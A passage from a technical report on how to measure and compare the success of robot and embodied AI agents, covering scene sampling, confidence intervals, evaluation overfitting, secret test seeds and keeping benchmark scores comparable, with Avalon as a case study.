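These intervals are only a guide, because the true spread between scenes will vary with the collection and the agent. They also apply only to more scenes of the same kind. The 1,000 ProcTHOR houses give a very precise estimate of success in ProcTHOR houses, but two of Khanna and colleagues' agents ranked in the opposite order on the scans. The 36 scanned buildings could still be the better test for predicting success in real homes.

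Khanna and colleagues' standard errors measure variation between three training runs tested in the same 36 buildings, but not the variation that would come from choosing different buildings. The advantage of training on hand-made houses is therefore less certain than the standard errors suggest, although the agents ranked in the same order in the Matterport3D buildings.

Comparing two policies takes more data than many robot papers collect. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials per policy, for a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With ten episodes in each scene and a between-scene spread of 20 points, the requirement rises to about 900 trials.

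Scores on single tasks are even less certain. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, uses ten episodes per task, which gives an interval of about ±30 points when a policy succeeds half the time. *RoboLab* therefore compares policies on their total scores and recommends at least 100 episodes to draw conclusions about a single task.

Some agents are too expensive to run that often. *JustRUA* (2026) tests agents that control robots using GPT-6, and one episode can require several million tokens (pieces of text) of input. The full test has 2,100 episodes over 42 tasks. The researchers made a smaller version with 111 episodes by running the 23 tasks with the most erratic results on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. Its overall score varied less than the score from running every task three times, which takes 126 episodes. But they chose the 23 tasks from one agent's results,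 and another agent might be erratic on different tasks. They use the small set only to compare designs, not to replace the full test.

### Giving two agents the same scenes

When two agents run in the same scenes, an easy set of kitchens raises both scores, and much of the error cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. If both agents have the same variances, the variance of the difference is

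$$\text{Var}(A - B) = 2\left[\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{KJ}\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' success rates across scenes. It is 1 if every scene is harder or easier for both agents by the same amount, and 0 if one agent's results in a scene don't help predict the other's. The table shows the effect with 10 scenes and 100 episodes per scene.

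| Scenes for the two agents | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| Different scenes | ±18 points |
| Same scenes, $\rho$ = 0.5 | ±13 points |
| Same scenes, $\rho$ = 0.8 | ±9 points |
| Same scenes, $\rho$ = 1 | ±4 points |

Miller calls this gain free because it requires no extra testing. Its size depends on how similar the agents are. In MolmoSpaces, π0.5 did better on mugs and the CAP policies did better on bottles, so a scene that was easy for one could be hard for the other. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that shared scenes are worse than separate ones when the agents' results are negatively correlated, and that a tester who overlooks this may be too confident.

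Gläßer and colleagues tried both approaches with two robots, Spot and Stretch, in laboratories in different countries. A program randomly arranged doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf unit, and a researcher built each arrangement from its seed. Across all arrangements, Spot opened 88% of drawers and Stretch opened 64%. But Spot opened 65% in one subset of the arrangements and Stretch opened 71% in another, so a small test that gave each robot different arrangements could have ranked them wrongly.

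With separate seeds, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 33 points for doors and 23 for drawers. Sharing half the seeds would lower these to 26 and 18, but their calculation assumes that $\rho$ is 1, which is optimistic for two robots with such different bodies.

Testers also have to make sure that every policy faces the same scenes. *WorldFailBench* (2026) describes a procedure for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, that tries seeds in order and keeps the first 50 scenes that pass a feasibility check. The accepted seeds differed between policies, so episode 7 might not be the same scene for two policies. For LIBERO, the researchers matched scenes by task, position in the list of starting states and a digital fingerprint of the file containing that list.

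In a real laboratory, even identical scenes may not be enough for a fair comparison. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in none of 8 from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. *Mulligan* therefore alternated between policies within one session and hid the policies' names from the people running the test.

Stopping a test early saves effort, but it can also make a false positive more likely. If a tester applies an ordinary significance test after every episode and stops as soon as one policy seems better, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Snyder and colleagues designed a test that allows for repeated checking, and it needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. Comparing many policies also adds chances of a false positive. Four policies make six pairs, so Snyder and colleagues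 divided the 5% risk of a false positive among the six comparisons.

### How a fixed test wears out

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in a test without doing well in the range of conditions that the test represents. In its extreme example, a program starts with the best solution to Mountain Car, a standard learning problem, and so outscores every program that has to learn it. As far as Whiteson and colleagues knew, E. Falkenauer was the first to identify this kind of tailoring of a program to its test environment, which he called method overfitting in 1998.

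Developers who try many settings on one environment gradually build knowledge of it into their designs, often without noticing, and Whiteson and colleagues did not accuse them of cheating. Separate training and test scenes do not prevent this build-up of knowledge if developers repeatedly use test scores to choose between versions.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent that are equally good over all homes, but each suits some homes better than others. In any one scene, a version's success rate typically differs by 9 percentage points from what the scene's general difficulty would predict. Averaged over 10 test scenes, this difference is typically 9/√10 ≈ 2.8 points, and the highest-scoring version's average will be about 5 points too high. Running that version again in the same scenes won't reveal the error, because it does suit them. With 1,000 test scenes, the highest average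 would be only about half a point too high.

Such selection is common even in careful work. Khanna and colleagues saved several versions of each agent during training, chose the one with the highest validation SPL and reported scores from validation scenes. If they used the same scenes to choose versions and to score them, the scores are probably slightly too high. The comparison between agents should be less affected, because they chose every agent's version in this way.

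Published scenes can also enter training data. *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) trained a model on data that included about 227,000 samples from HM3D and 138,000 from Matterport3D. The researchers removed the scenes they planned to use for testing, but other teams may test in different ones. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), for example, introduces a navigation benchmark that takes 85 of its 170 scenes from Matterport3D. Only 29 of Matterport3D's 90 buildings are outside the standard training split, so earlier agents could have trained in at least 56 of the 85.

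There is less direct evidence that reuse has distorted the rankings. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) lists overfitting to fixed test sets among the known causes of misleading success rates for robot policies. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) cites a more reassuring result from ImageNet, a heavily used collection of labelled photographs. When researchers built a new test set by the original method, the ranking of models hardly changed. But ImageNet has tens of thousands of test photographs, while a navigation test may have only 36 buildings, so choosing agents by their navigation scores is much more likely to favour those that happen to suit the test buildings.

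### What new scenes repair

Drawing new scenes for each test removes any advantage from adapting to particular ones, and it reveals some useful abilities that a test on a single scene would miss. Whiteson and colleagues compared learning programs that divide the range of each sensor reading into cells. On a single environment, a designer can look up the right range, so a program that finds it automatically has no advantage. They created many variants with different ranges, tuned the programs on 25 and tested them on 100 others. The program that found the range automatically did significantly better than one with a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and about as well as one given the right range each time.

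Adding new scenes doesn't fix faulty scoring rules, because the same errors can recur in every scene that uses them. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* examines a task in which the robot should shake a bottle, but the scoring program also accepts a robot that just lifts it 3 centimetres. *Faster and Better?* (2026) describes another benchmark that gives a robot credit for taking a juice carton from the fridge even if it drops the carton on the way out.

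New scenes from the same generator also do little to test whether an agent relies on that generator's patterns. ProcTHOR's code is public, and a developer with a suitable workstation could generate 10 million training houses in 1,000 hours. An agent trained on them might score very well in new ProcTHOR houses by learning where the program puts things.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the generator represents. Whiteson and colleagues consider it desirable to fit an agent to the conditions where people will use it, but not to fit it to a test at the expense of its performance in those conditions. They discuss a competition in which a simulated helicopter must hover in an unknown wind. If the simulated winds match the real ones, developers should tune for them, but if the organisers have only a rough idea of real winds, a program tuned to the simulated ones may fail outdoors.

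When the match is uncertain, Whiteson and colleagues propose hiding the generator's settings as well as its test scenes. Developers receive a limited set of sample environments, and a neutral organiser tests their agents on others. Whiteson and colleagues consider this practical for a competition but probably not for comparing agents over many years, because someone would have to keep the secret throughout. For long-term comparisons they recommend public settings with newly drawn environments, although this gives weaker protection.

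### Secret seeds, assets and ranges

A tester can keep different parts of a generator secret, usually by running agents on a hidden test server.

| Kept secret | What a developer can still do | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Train on unlimited scenes from the same generator | The agent has not just memorised the test scenes |
| Object models | Learn the generator's layouts and placement rules | The agent can also handle unfamiliar shapes |
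| Ranges of factors, such as clutter or room size | Train on a wider range than the test is likely to need | The agent does not depend on one known range |

Keeping the seeds secret is the easiest safeguard, but the seeds must come from a large range. If a generator accepted only a million seeds, a developer could produce every possible test house in about 100 hours at ProcTHOR's speed. Organisers should also draw the seeds after teams submit their agents, so that nobody can tune an agent to a leaked list.

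Adding unpublished object models would make a test broader and needn't take much work, since a tester could add a few hundred to ProcTHOR without writing new placement rules. This would show whether agents recognise a fridge model they haven't seen before. Because the placement rules would stay the same, it would not show whether agents could find a fridge in an unusual place, such as the middle of a room.

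Keeping the range of test conditions secret comes closest to testing whether an agent can cope with surprises, but it also makes the results easiest to dispute. A team whose robot failed in near darkness could fairly object that nobody had mentioned darkness. Organisers could publish broad limits, such as the dimmest light they might use, and hide how often each condition occurs. Developers would then have a reason to train for the whole range.

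Randomly drawn tests also create a new way to cheat. A laboratory that generates its own seeds could run ten samples and report only the best. Gläßer and colleagues therefore want a central service to issue the seeds and record the results. Their system still relies on laboratories to report successes honestly, so they suggest requiring videos as proof.

### Keeping scores comparable over time

A seed identifies a scene only for one version of the generator and its asset library. If programmers add a chair model or change the order of the random choices, the same seed may produce a different house. A tester should therefore save the finished scenes as well as the seeds, and record the starting positions and the versions of the simulator, rendering software and scoring program.

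Saved scenes can still behave differently when the software changes, as Kim and colleagues found when they repeated their stability test in a second simulator. *Faster and Better?* shows that small changes to scoring can also matter, because the success rate on a scanning task can depend on the distance at which the program accepts a scan. Changing this distance may affect some policies more than others.

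Rerunning old agents can detect such changes. *Nautilus* (2026), which connects robot policies to benchmarks, ran published policies through its new connections to LIBERO, RoboCasa and other simulators, and most scores stayed close to the originals. A benchmark's maintainers could do the same after every update. If an old agent's score moved by 5 points, scores from before and after the update would not be comparable.

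A frozen sample is best for ranking because every agent runs in the same houses, while new houses can show whether developers have adapted to the frozen ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 frozen houses, and its maintainers draw 1,000 new ones from the same generator. They test a recent agent and an older one finished before the frozen houses were public.

| Agent | Frozen houses | New houses | Drop |
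|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 72% | 64% | 8 points |
| Older | 60% | 59% | 1 point |

The older agent's small drop suggests that the new houses are about as hard as the frozen ones. The recent agent lost 7 points more, probably because its developers had adapted it to the frozen sample. But with one episode per house, chance could produce a difference of up to about 6 points, so the maintainers should repeat the check with more houses before replacing the sample.

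### How Avalon sampled its worlds

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) introduces a 3D survival game that tests agents on a fixed sample of generated worlds and makes the generator public. The game has 20 tasks, each with its own world generator. In every task the agent has to find and eat food, and it may have to climb a cliff, build a bridge or avoid a predator on the way. The tests use 50 fixed worlds per task, or 1,000 in all.

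The researchers generated the worlds at random and replaced only those that players reported as practically impossible. Only one of the original 1,000 was truly impossible. They also made sure the sample covered each generator's range, so the worlds for the eating task include every type of food. A purely random sample of 50 might have missed some of the rarer foods.

Fifty worlds are few for judging a single task. If an agent passed half of them, the 95% interval would be ±14 percentage points. The total over all 20 tasks is more precise. Albrecht and colleagues reported that the agent with the longest training scored 0.228 ± 0.015 overall and 0.731 ± 0.097 on the eating task alone, where 1 is average human performance. That agent never saw the same world twice in training, so it can't have got its score by memorising particular worlds. But it found some odd solutions, such as opening doors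 by jumping while holding the latch, and new worlds with the same doors would not have exposed this trick as a weakness.

The human scores come from 32 people, who played for about 215 hours in total, with at least five players in each world. Albrecht and colleagues published recordings of these games but advised against testing an agent in the same worlds after training it to imitate the recordings. Researchers who use the recordings can draw new test worlds from the same generators, but those worlds have no human scores, so they would have to recruit players again or compare the agents' raw rewards.

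Avalon is also deterministic, so the same seed and actions always produce the same result. A tester can therefore replay an agent's recorded actions after a software update to check whether anything has changed. Imbue says on the benchmark's page, *Avalon* (2022), that it has turned to agents that work with text and code and doesn't expect to add many significant features. Major changes are therefore unlikely, which should make later scores easy to compare with earlier ones, but the worlds will probably not become more varied as agents improve.
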